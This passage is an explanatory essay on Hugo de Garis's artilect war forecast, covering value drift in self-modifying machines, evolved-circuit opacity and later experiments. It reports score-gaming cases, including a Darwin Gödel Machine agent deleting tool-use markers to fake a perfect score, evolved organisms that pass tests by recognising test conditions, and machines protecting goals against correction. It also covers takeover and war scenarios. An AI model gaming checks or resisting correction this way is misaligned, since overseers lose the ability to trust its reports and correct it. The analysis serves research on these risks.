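### What follows and what does not

De Garis claims in the essay only that nobody can rule out artilects turning hostile, not that they will or even that they probably will. This makes the argument hard to refute, but a poor guide to how worried anyone should be. A stronger version would add that concern for humans is rather specific, so random changes are more likely to damage it than strengthen it, just as random changes to a watch are more likely to stop it than improve its timekeeping. De Garis comes closest to this when he points out that humans kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms.

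Part of de Garis's argument is true by definition. He defines an artilect as a machine beyond human control, which excludes obedient machines, so nobody can control an artilect. This doesn't mean that anyone will build one. That depends on whether engineers who can build clever, obedient machines will stop there. De Garis thought military rivalry, among other things, would push them to go further, and this is part of his prediction of a war.

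The third step is the weakest. De Garis is right that a finite machine has a top level with nothing above it, but he doesn't consider that this level could still evaluate a proposed change to itself by checking whether the change would serve its current goals.

The move from there to survival is also doubtful. Selection for survival needs a population in which some members die or fail to reproduce, and a single machine that keeps changing itself and never dies is not under that kind of selection. De Garis noticed part of the difficulty. He asked whether an experimental artilect would agree to be "terminated" if its parents judged it a failure, and he suggested three alternatives. The artilects could limit the number of experiments, which he thought would lead to stagnation, replace old artilects with new ones, or migrate into space for more resources. Survival becomes a standard only if some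 artilects die or run short of what they need. Even then, selection need not work against humans at first. Dogs and wheat have multiplied because people find them useful, and machines might multiply for the same reason as long as people control the electricity and the factories.

The last two steps are stronger. De Garis gives no numbers, but a calculation shows why random changes are a problem for any fixed rule. Suppose that each self-modification has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the moral circuits, and that nothing repairs the damage. The chance that the circuits are still intact after 1,000 changes is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After 5,000 changes it is below 1%. If the machine catches 99 out of every 100 damaging changes before adopting them, the chance of no damage after 1,000 changes rises to 99%, but after 100,000 changes it is back down to 37%.

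If every change carries the same risk of breaking the moral circuits, however small, they will almost certainly break eventually. They have some chance of lasting forever only if the risk shrinks so quickly from one change to the next that the sum of all the risks stays finite.

A machine might be able to reduce the risk in ways an animal cannot. It can store an exact copy of its moral circuits and compare them with the copy after every experiment. It can also leave them out of the experiments, and de Garis himself mentions that artilects might experiment on only parts of themselves. However, keeping a rule unchanged may not be enough. Asimov's first law, for example, forbids a robot to harm a human being. If an experiment alters the parts of the machine that recognise humans or predict harm, the unchanged rule will forbid different things.

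### Would a capable machine protect its goals?

The best-known reply to the idea of drifting values came long after de Garis's essay. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most rational systems would try to preserve their present goals. Suppose a machine has the goal of keeping a reservoir full, and it evaluates a change that would give it the goal of keeping the reservoir empty. It predicts that the change would lead to an empty reservoir. That is a bad result by its present goal, so it rejects the change without needing a higher standard.

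A theoretical design called the Gödel machine has a similar logic. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, the score it tries to maximise. The program can evaluate changes to any part of itself using its current utility function, so in theory it is a direct counterexample to de Garis's third step. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will be beneficial.

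So the reply works best for a machine that has definite goals and can predict how a change will affect them. De Garis's fourth step raises a problem here that he didn't mention. If understanding a change to a mind takes a greater intellect than that mind has, an artilect can't fully understand a successor more intelligent than itself, and is in the same position as the humans who built it. It could refuse every change it didn't understand, but then it would stop improving. A machine that wanted to become more capable so that it could serve its goals better might well accept some risk that those goals would change.

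The reply also gives no reassurance if the goals are wrong to begin with. A machine that protects its goals will protect a builder's mistake just as firmly, and may resist correction. On Omohundro's argument, the danger therefore lies in the original design rather than in later changes.

Finally, some machines may have no goals in the required sense. A module evolved on the CAM-Brain Machine had no representation of its purpose and no way to block a mutation. A brain built from thousands of such modules might behave as though it had goals without storing them in any one place, and it could hardly protect them from change if it couldn't locate them.

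### Black boxes

De Garis argued in his 1990 essay that humans cannot foresee how an artilect will change because it is more intelligent than they are. His 1996 paper on CAM-Brain contains a second reason, which applies to far simpler machines. He called it the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms, meaning that the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant as long as the fitness scores keep rising. This was his case for evolutionary engineering. The drawback is that the products "tend to be black boxes", so he conceded that the method might not be good science. He expected analysis of CAM-Brain's circuits to be impractical.

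De Garis saw this mainly as an advantage. He predicted that most 21st-century technologies would be based on complexity independence, because engineers would soon have to deal with systems of a trillion trillion components. At the end of the paper he called the long-term prospects of brain building "terrifying", but he attributed this to the artilect's superior intelligence and the politics it would cause, rather than to the black boxes.

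The two arguments still fit together. If evolved circuits are opaque, the fourth step no longer depends on superhuman intelligence, because people might fail to understand even a machine no cleverer than an insect.

But an opaque machine isn't necessarily hostile. Most people can't explain how their own brains recognise a face, and nobody thinks this makes them dangerous. Opacity does, however, prevent people from checking a machine by reading its design. That leaves testing, which only shows how the machine behaves under the conditions somebody thought to try.

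De Garis hoped to build the first "Darwin Machine", by which he meant a machine that evolves its own architecture. Despite the name, it lacked the feature that made the Darwinian artilect frightening, because people set its fitness score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares selection by a human-set score to a breeder picking the fastest horses. Natural selection has no such target, and whatever survives and reproduces spreads. Experiments with human-set scores can therefore test whether evolved machines are hard to understand, but not what a machine would do if survival were its only standard.

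### Can anyone understand an evolved circuit?

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex carried out the classic experiment and presented it at a conference in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, published the following year, describes how he used a genetic algorithm to configure a 10 × 10-cell corner of an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the circuit couldn't work. Without them, it had to tell apart periods about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal needs to cross a cell.

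The 100 cells took 1,800 bits to configure, about one-fiftieth the length of a CBM chromosome. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each string into the real chip and fed it ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. Fitness was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The next generation consisted of the best string, unchanged, and 49 offspring of the fitter strings, with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

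At five seconds per test, the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the best circuit worked almost perfectly, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He traced every path through the wires and cells to the output, and found that only about half of the 100 cells were on one. He also fixed cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit could do without. The circuit needed several cells that had no path to the output. They must have affected their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through a very local physical interaction. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and relied on peculiarities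 of the individual chip.

This is strong evidence of opacity, especially as the circuit was so small. But by 2002, Bird and Layzell could partly explain it in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. The timing depended on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that made the circuit's internal delays vary with the input frequency.

De Garis's modules were opaque because of the number of their parts and connections, whereas Thompson's black boxes came partly from physics that the chip's designers had meant to exclude. The CBM ran a purely digital model, so it had no hidden physical influences. An engineer could in principle have recorded every pulse in a module and still not have known why that arrangement of neurons worked.

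Bird and Layzell's own experiments show that an evolved circuit can be hard to understand even with only ten parts. Layzell had built a board on which programmable switches could connect components in almost any arrangement. He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs came within 1% of the 25 kHz target, but the researchers found it hard to establish how the successful circuits worked. When they swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They also simulated a circuit, including all the stray capacitance they expected it to have, but the simulation didn't oscillate.

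Some of the oscillators had passed every test but stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Opacity is a practical problem here because an engineer who doesn't know what a circuit depends on doesn't know which conditions to test.

### Good scores for the wrong behaviour

Some of Layzell's other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated quickly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The fitness test sampled each circuit's output for only about two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

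The design of the score made this possible. In Layzell's preliminary experiments, the score rewarded only real oscillation, but ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had almost no successes to select from. He therefore also gave credit for the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. This got the search started, but it also rewarded amplifiers, which can work as radios when connected to an aerial. Bird and Layzell understood fairly well how the radio worked in general, and in some ways better than they understood the oscillators that did what Layzell wanted.

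Thompson had avoided a similar problem. A circuit that connected its input directly to its output should have earned no credit, but his equipment measured the two tones slightly differently, which would have given it some. He found that the search could get stuck on such circuits, so he corrected the score with two constants that differ by less than 1%.

Other researchers had seen similar results. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories of surprising results from digital evolution, received 90 and published 32. In one, a program called GenProg evolved repairs to faulty software and scored them by the tests they passed. Given a sorting program that sometimes left numbers in the wrong order, it evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched files containing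 the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which the test gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate.

The collection can't show how often this happens, since its editors asked for surprises and picked the best. They think the most common surprise in the field, though, is probably a gap between the behaviour researchers want and the behaviour they score. In the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the scores or forbidding certain actions.

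Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in a modern system that modifies itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to read, write and run software. The agent looks at records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version is then tested on programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system chooses later parents from this archive and is more likely to pick those with higher scores and fewer offspring. The language model itself does not change.

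After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The team found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Some of the improvements carried over to other language models and to the benchmark the agents had not evolved on, so the agents had not just learned to exploit one test.

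In a separate run of 150 rounds, the team gave the machine a different problem. When a conversation became very long, the language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool. For example, it would write that some tests had all passed when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record a special marker every time it really used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was fake. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks and told the agents not to change the markers.

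One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, so the detector could not find invented results, though the model could still invent them. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and report that this kind of workaround was more common when the agents could see them.

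This case is good evidence of score-gaming but poor evidence of opacity, because the agent wrote its changes in ordinary Python and the team could read exactly which lines it had deleted. Nobody can read the agent's underlying language model that way, but the loophole was in the readable code.

Neither the 1990 essay nor the 1996 paper describes score-gaming, a real danger that de Garis's argument needs to account for. In the essay, trouble begins when machines drop the standards that humans gave them. In the paper, a rising score is enough to evolve systems that "function as desired". But the experiments show that a machine can keep to exactly the standard it was given and still do the wrong thing, without superhuman intelligence, a changed goal or a wish to survive. In this respect, de Garis was too confident about evolution under human control.

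### Has any experiment shown values drifting?

The main results so far compare as follows:

| Experiment | Hard to explain? | High score without doing the task? | What decided which designs lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone discriminator | Yes, though partly explained later | No, in the final circuit | Difference in voltage between two tones |
| Bird and Layzell's oscillators | Yes | No | Strength, frequency and steadiness of the signal |
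| Their radio circuits | Partly | Yes | The same score |
| GenProg's faulty repairs | No | Yes | Tests passed or match to stored answers |
| Zhang and colleagues' tool-use run | No, the edits were readable | Yes, for one agent | Score for not faking tool use |

None of these experiments shows values drifting. In each one, people set the standard from outside and kept it fixed while the designs changed. Nothing in a tone discriminator could reasonably count as a value, either.

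Some experiments in Lehman and colleagues' collection are closer to de Garis's essay, because they involve simulated organisms that compete to reproduce. In one, organisms could release a molecule that benefited all their neighbours but put the organism making it at a disadvantage. The researchers first kept the disadvantage small, and populations evolved that produced the molecule. When the researchers increased the disadvantage, most populations quickly lost the genes for making the molecule, but a few kept them, even when this second stage was repeated many times. In those few, the genes often overlapped with others needed for metabolism, so a mutation that removed the helpful behaviour was likely to damage something vital as well.

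This is the closest parallel in these sources to de Garis's changing moral circuits. It suggests that under selection for survival, a helpful behaviour lasts as long as it benefits the organism or is tied to something the organism can't do without. But the organisms had no moral attitudes and did not experiment on themselves. The helpful genes also disappeared because the researchers made them a disadvantage and selection removed them, not through aimless change.

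Another case shows how hard it can be to impose a human standard on organisms that are evolving to reproduce. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. When Ofria made the inputs match the normal environment, organisms evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

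Ofria's organisms didn't know they were being tested, and they had no earlier loyalty to lose. But his experiment partly supports de Garis by showing that when survival conflicts with a human rule, selection can produce behaviour that passes the test while defeating its purpose.

Evolution can also work against change. Researchers have sometimes let a population evolve its own mutation rate, expecting better results, but the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that mutated less had healthier offspring in the short run, although the population could no longer adapt. This resembles Omohundro's goal preservation, though without goals or foresight, and the "stagnation" that de Garis expected if artilects limited their experiments. He seems to have assumed that Darwinian machines would keep changing, but here selection stopped the change. According to Lehman and colleagues,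 the effect disappears when selection doesn't force the search to focus on short-term gains.

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments on its own structure, so it tests the second step of de Garis's argument in a limited form. It doesn't test the third, because Zhang and colleagues kept control of the benchmarks and the machine couldn't alter the process that chose parents and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues recognised that such a system might not keep rules its makers built in, and said that giving it an incentive to keep them was a challenge. They suggested, as one option, adding a part that the system can't modify and that can evaluate the rest and halt it. De Garis would probably have replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way around this safeguard, but he gave no argument about it specifically.

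Later systems have moved further in the direction he described. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure based on whole family lines of agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. That procedure is one of the fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. But de Garis's third step is about a machine that has to judge a change to its own standard for judging changes, which is different from editing the procedure that makes them.

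## Why did de Garis predict a war over intelligent machines, and why did he keep building them?

De Garis expected humans to fight the artilect war against each other, probably before anyone had built an advanced artilect. Since nobody could guarantee that such a machine would stay friendly, he thought some people would accept the risk and others would kill to prevent it. He repeated the forecast for more than twenty years, and over that time he raised the predicted death toll and moved the war to a later date.

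### How the forecast changed

In his 1990 essay, de Garis expected humanity to face the question in 20 to 50 years, or between about 2009 and 2039. He foresaw a bitter conflict between Cosmists and Terras "on a planetary and military scale" but didn't estimate how many people would die. He thought spacecraft might offer a way out by taking the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences themselves. But he doubted this would satisfy every Terra politician, because the artilects might come back.

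He soon moved the arrival of artilects to "late into the 21st century", in a 1996 book chapter quoted in the Wikipedia article *Hugo de Garis*. In August 1997, *Wired* published Kristi Coale's interview with him, *The Architect of Man's Demise*. Hal Finney, a programmer, summarised his views from *Wired* the same day in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997). By then the Terras were called Terrans, and de Garis expected the Cosmists to escape into space from a Terran-dominated Earth. Finney noticed that this resembled Hans Moravec's suggestion that machines in space might leave the Earth alone for a while.

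De Garis's forecast included a death toll by September 1999, when a mailing-list message headed *Artilects & stuff* quoted him as saying that a war killing billions was "almost inevitable" before 2100. He set out the forecast in full in the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, published as a book in 2005, and summarized it in a 2008 conference paper.

| Version | Camps | Time of the conflict | Deaths | What the Cosmists do |
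|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 essay | Cosmists and Terras | Artilects possible in 20 to 50 years | No figure | Perhaps emigrate to a distant planet |
| 2001 draft | Cosmists and Terrans, perhaps Cyborgs | Second half of the century, probably late | Billions | Hide on an asteroid and arm themselves |
| 2008 paper | Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs | Late in the century | Billions | Prepare for a Terran coup and purge |

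The Cyborgs are people who want to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains. De Garis called them "Cyborgists" in a 2007 interview with Norm Nason, *Hugo de Garis*. In 1990 he saw the space colony as a way to avoid the war, but by 2001 he described it as a secret base from which the Cosmists might fight it.

De Garis expected to die peacefully in the 2030s, before the war began, but some of his shorter-term predictions can be checked. He thought a brain-building industry would be thriving by 2020. A neural network industry was thriving by then, although its engineers trained their networks instead of evolving them. He was too optimistic about public attention. In 2001 he expected the issue to be on everyone's mind within a few years, and *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that he expected it to be mainstream by 2014, helped by a Hollywood film on which he was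 the technical consultant. He has continued to discuss the subject, and in June 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* announced a new 90-minute interview with him.

### A computer the size of an asteroid

De Garis began his forecast with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extended the trend until a single atom would hold one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An asteroid-sized computer could then hold 10^40 bits. That figure is reasonable, since a rocky asteroid about six kilometres across contains roughly 10^40 atoms. His date was wrong, because commercial memory still uses far more than one atom per bit.

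In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), a web essay, he assumed that each bit could switch in a femtosecond, or 10^−15 seconds. With 10^40 bits, the asteroid would make 10^55 switches a second. For the human brain, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and 10 bits a second per connection, which gives 10^16 bits a second. The asteroid would process 10^39 times as much as a brain. His figures vary, and the 2008 paper has 10^52 switches for the asteroid, but a thousandfold error would not change the argument.

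Heat is a more serious problem. A computer that erases a bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If every switch in the asteroid erased a bit, it would give off about 3 × 10^34 watts, tens of millions of times the output of the Sun. De Garis knew this, which is why he told Nason that reversible computing, a way of calculating without erasing information, was the foundation of the artilect. The computing would have to be almost perfectly reversible, because if one switch in a million erased a bit, the asteroid would still give off many times as much power as the Sun.

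The asteroid could not think as a single mind at anything like that speed, either. Light takes about 20 microseconds to cross six kilometres, and each bit could switch 20 billion times in that time, so distant parts would have to work more or less independently.

De Garis conceded that speed and memory do not add up to intelligence. In a 2008 paper, he wrote that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but far from intelligent by human standards. He expected molecule-sized robots to reveal how the brain works, after which engineers would copy its principles, but this was a hope about neuroscience that nothing in the physics guarantees.

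The war de Garis predicted could start without an asteroid-sized machine, because people might fear one that was only somewhat more capable than they were. The enormous estimates of computing power matter more to the Cosmists, because that scale makes an artilect seem like a god.

### From household robots to a first strike

In the 2001 draft, de Garis imagines the trouble starting at home, as people buy cleaning robots, teaching machines and robot companions, replace them every few years with better ones, and begin to notice that the machines are catching up with them. He expects companies and armies to keep developing the machines because they have too much at stake to stop. In particular, he expects rivalry between the United States and China, since neither defence ministry could let the other have smarter robot soldiers.

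In de Garis's scenario, something then goes wrong. He could not say what, but his examples include a household robot that poisons its owners, robot soldiers that get out of control, and a network of artilects that blackmails its programmers. The public demands a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations tries to impose one. A country such as Japan, which has few raw materials and might depend on its robot industry, resists the limit for a time. Terran governments spy on researchers and drive them out of universities. He thought every country would probably adopt Terran policies eventually.

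The committed Cosmists then form a secret society and move a few hundred people to an asteroid, perhaps disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They build artilects there and develop a weapon to deter attack, such as an artificial plague that destroys human brains. When the Terrans discover the colony, each side threatens to annihilate the other. De Garis called this only a sample scenario and said the details did not matter much to him.

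In the 2008 version, the war takes place mostly on Earth, where de Garis expects a world government by mid-century. Terrans seize this government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have followed the public debate and armed themselves. The Terrans have to strike before anyone builds advanced artilects, while they are still fighting other humans and might win. They would certainly lose if minds far beyond their own turned against them.

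De Garis's prediction of an artilect war requires a period of years in which machines are capable enough to terrify people but not to decide the outcome themselves. He recognised that if machines suddenly improved themselves beyond human control, there would be no time for a war and the debate would be irrelevant. He thought this unlikely for about 50 years, because he expected researchers to work out the brain one piece at a time.

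Governments do not always strike when they are tempted to attack an opponent before it grows stronger. In the late 1940s, some Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal, but the United States did not launch one. De Garis compared the standoff over his asteroid to the Cold War balance of terror, which ended without a nuclear war.

### How evenly would people divide?

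De Garis based his pessimism partly on votes he held at the end of his talks, when he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the split was usually close to even, anywhere from 40/60 to 60/40. He wondered whether people were voting at random because the ideas were new to them. He therefore described the horrors of the war and the Terran case more vividly in his talks, but the votes stayed close to even.

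People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are not a random sample of the public, and raising a hand doesn't commit them to act. De Garis also found that most of his listeners were torn, as he was, and only a minority clearly belonged to one camp. He took this as a sign of a bitter war to come. But people who see the force of both positions are unlikely to join a campaign of extermination, and politicians usually rely on such people to reach a settlement.

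In his scenario, de Garis expected fear to push most people to the Terran side as the danger came close, leaving the Cosmists with a few hundred colonists on one asteroid. The evenly split votes support a forecast of planetary civil war between equal halves of humanity, but they don't support a forecast of a siege of that asteroid. The siege forecast depends on whether a tiny group could acquire a weapon that kills billions.

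### Is there really no compromise?

De Garis writes that he lay awake trying to find a realistic way to avoid the war and failed. He considered several proposals and rejected each of them:

- Sending the Cosmists away does not protect the Earth, since their artilects could return from any distance.
- Turning everyone into Cyborgs would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. Many people would refuse, and by his figures even a cubic millimetre of atomic-scale circuitry would outperform the rest of a person's brain billions of trillions of times over. To a Terran, the Cyborg would be an "artilect in human disguise".
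- Living peacefully alongside artilects means trusting them, and the Terrans would not take that risk.
- A limit on machine intelligence might work for a while, but some countries would resist it and Cosmists would break it in secret.

These replies have some force, and de Garis is surely right that not everybody would want to become a Cyborg. But he makes compromise impossible mainly by defining the Terrans as people who accept no risk at all, which means never building an artilect. Real people who oppose a dangerous technology seldom demand zero risk, and Terrans who started a world war would be taking a serious risk themselves.

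De Garis usually presents the choice as a few million dead Cosmists against billions of people saved, which contradicts his prediction that the Cosmists will be ready and the war will kill billions. Suppose that ten billion people are alive and that a war would kill three billion of them but would certainly prevent artilects. For a Terran who counts only those ten billion lives, starting the war makes sense only if the chance that artilects would kill everyone is above 30%. If the war has just an even chance of stopping artilects, that threshold rises to about 46%. A Terran who also counts future generations would fight at a much lower risk, because the survivors of a war could have descendants.

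The limit on intelligence is the most promising of the compromises, but de Garis is inconsistent about whether it could work. He worries that police could not enforce it if people could build artilects in their basements. A few pages later, when he explains why the Cosmists need a well-equipped colony, he says isolated individuals would be unlikely to get the equipment. If building an artilect takes a large organisation, inspectors have something to look for. They might still fail, but then the war would result from a failure of inspection and trust, as in arms control, rather than from two philosophies that can never coexist.

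### How he arrived at "gigadeath"

De Garis coined "gigadeath" for a war that kills billions. The graph in his 2008 paper shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second World War. He extends the curve to the late 21st century, where it reaches "billions".

De Garis's arithmetic is correct. The Second World War came about 130 years after the Napoleonic Wars and, by his figures, was 50 to 100 times as deadly. The same increase over another 130 years would mean a war around 2070 that kills between 2.5 and 10 billion people.

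But the curve has only three real points, and the first is probably too low. Historians commonly estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed 3 to 6 million people, including civilians. If the true figure was 5 million, the same method gives 0.5 to 2 billion deaths. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864. Including it makes the rise much less regular, because that is at least as many deaths as he gives for the First World War, which came half a century later.

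De Garis doesn't allow for population growth, either. The Second World War killed roughly 2 to 4% of the people then alive. The same share of ten billion people would be about 200 to 400 million, well short of gigadeath.

In the 2001 essay, de Garis extrapolates from a different figure, 200 million political deaths in the 20th century, and in 2008 he raises that total to 300 million. Both totals include purges and genocides as well as wars, so they don't belong on the same curve. A total for one century also can't show a trend.

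Even a perfect curve would show only how many people a major war might kill, not whether one will happen. De Garis called gigadeath the "characteristic" toll of a major war in the late 21st century, but his reason for expecting such a war was the quarrel between Cosmists and Terrans. Some of his critics challenged that reason. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, quotes the Italian writer Giulio Prisco, who was confident that Cosmists would not start a war because humanity was gradually becoming gentler, and criticises this as a story of progress. De Garis expected the Terrans to attack first, so gentler Cosmists would not be enough to prevent the war he predicted.

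De Garis could have made a better case for his predicted death toll without the graph. His 1990 essay mentions a nuclear war, fought with weapons that existed then, in which billions would die. A war with worse weapons could plausibly kill as many.

### Why he kept building

In his 1990 essay, de Garis compares AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He writes that few of those physicists thought hard at first about what splitting the atom would mean for humanity. He considered an artilect more dangerous than a bomb in one respect, because a bomb has no intelligence and people control it. He later compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and saw early that it could lead to a bomb.

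The comparison with Szilard fits de Garis in that both men saw a danger early and worked on the technology anyway. But Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission results secret, and he pressed the American government to work on a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In 1945 he organised a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. De Garis publicised his results. He had no particular enemy to forestall, and he wanted what he was building to exist.

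De Garis wavered in public about whether intelligent machines should be built. For about ten years he presented the two sides without choosing between them, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to make a choice that he avoided. He then declared himself a Cosmist "deep down", though not completely, because he reasoned that a full Cosmist would work quietly and warn nobody. In the 2001 essay he asks himself which side he is on and answers "I'm both". In the draft he describes a recurrent nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants, and adds that the Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, so genocide was not an abstraction to him. Some people told him that he deserved to be killed if he went on with his work, and he replied that they were among the first Terrans. In a June 2000 message headed *Hugo de Garis*, Bryan Moss described a television programme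 in which de Garis said people often asked whether he was some sort of Frankenstein, and that he thought he was.

De Garis kept building mainly because of what he called the "big picture". Humans live about 80 years, on one planet, in a universe that is billions of years old and contains some trillion trillion stars. An artilect could live indefinitely, explore that universe and perhaps understand it. De Garis rejected traditional religion but felt religious awe at this prospect, and he described Cosmism as a scientist's religion.

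De Garis argues that humans do not matter because the universe is so large, but by that reasoning an artilect the size of an asteroid does not matter either. He says that humanity's disappearance would not matter to the universe. The same would be true if nobody built artilects, yet he calls that outcome a "cosmic tragedy".

In weighing the choice, he also wrote that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He doesn't explain the number, but it is close to his ratio of processing speeds. If speed determined worth, each of the supercomputers he mentioned in 2008 would have been worth nearly as much as a person, which nobody believed.

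De Garis supported his view with a story in which an extraterrestrial visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters all the bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger organisms. There will never be plants, animals, people or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis expects the reader to see this as a tragedy, even though the rise of larger organisms was "no picnic" for the bacteria. He suggests that artilects might produce something as far beyond Beethoven as Beethoven is beyond bacteria.

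The story shows why someone might regret a permanent ban. But bacteria have no plans or attachments to lose. They also still live almost everywhere on Earth, including inside people, so the example fits coexistence better than replacement. De Garis also admits that humans are too limited to know what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth would be, which makes it hard to say that it would be worth billions of lives.

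He also had more modest, practical reasons to continue. He thought human-level AI was decades away and useful robots would meanwhile free people from boring and dangerous work. He considered it premature to stop research in 2001 and believed humanity should debate the question early, enjoy the benefits for 30 or 40 years, and decide whether to go further once machines came close to being much cleverer than people.

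This position is reasonable on its own, but it conflicts with his forecast. He predicted that by the time the decision came, the world economy would depend on intelligent machines, and industry and the armed forces would resist any limit. By his own account, every decade of building makes it harder to stop. He also called the rise of the artilect probably inevitable, in which case his warning could do little good. If it was not inevitable, his work helped make it more likely.

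De Garis's desire to warn the public conflicted with his desire to continue his research. A reader of his essays advised him to tell fewer horror stories, in case the public demanded a ban on his work. De Garis replied that he felt a moral duty to warn people, but that he would take the advice seriously because he yielded to pressure enough to keep his work going.

### Risk without consent

De Garis included one of the strongest objections to his own work among the Terrans' arguments, under the name "Cosmist inconsideration". A Cosmist who builds an artilect risks other people's lives as well as his own. If the machine turns hostile, it may kill billions who never agreed to the experiment, and moving the laboratory to another planet doesn't remove the danger to them.

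De Garis wrote this speech with passion and gave the Cosmists no direct reply to it. When Nason asked him in 2007 why he continued, he said that a strong Cosmist values artilects above the survival of humanity and accepts the risk. That explains a Cosmist's motive, but it doesn't give anyone the right to accept the risk for other people.

De Garis's best answer is that his warning was meant to give humanity the chance to stop people like him, and a public decision would be a form of consent. Societies sometimes impose risks on unwilling minorities by majority vote, such as by building a dam above a town. But engineers can estimate the risk from a dam, it threatens a limited number of people, and the town usually gains something from it. De Garis thought nobody could estimate the risk from an artilect, and if things went badly, the losers would include everyone who had voted no and all the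 children too young to vote.

His Cosmists would not respect the result either. In his scenario, nearly every country forbids artilects, and the Cosmists go to an asteroid and build them anyway. De Garis calls their leaders ruthless men, but he shares their goal and expects them to win in the end. If he would accept only a decision in his favour, he has not really asked for consent.

The same objection applies to the Terrans, because most of the billions killed in their war would be bystanders who had not agreed to it either.

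### The two camps in 2025 and 2026

Some people in AI now hold views that de Garis would have recognised. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, said in a 2025 interview that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable, and encouraged people to view it positively. These are the goals of the Cosmists and the Cyborgs, respectively. On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. This is the closest parallel to a Terran first strike, though a government would be attacking computers to enforce a treaty. De Garis was also right that military planners would take an interest. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial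 Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade and calls for a new philosophy of war.

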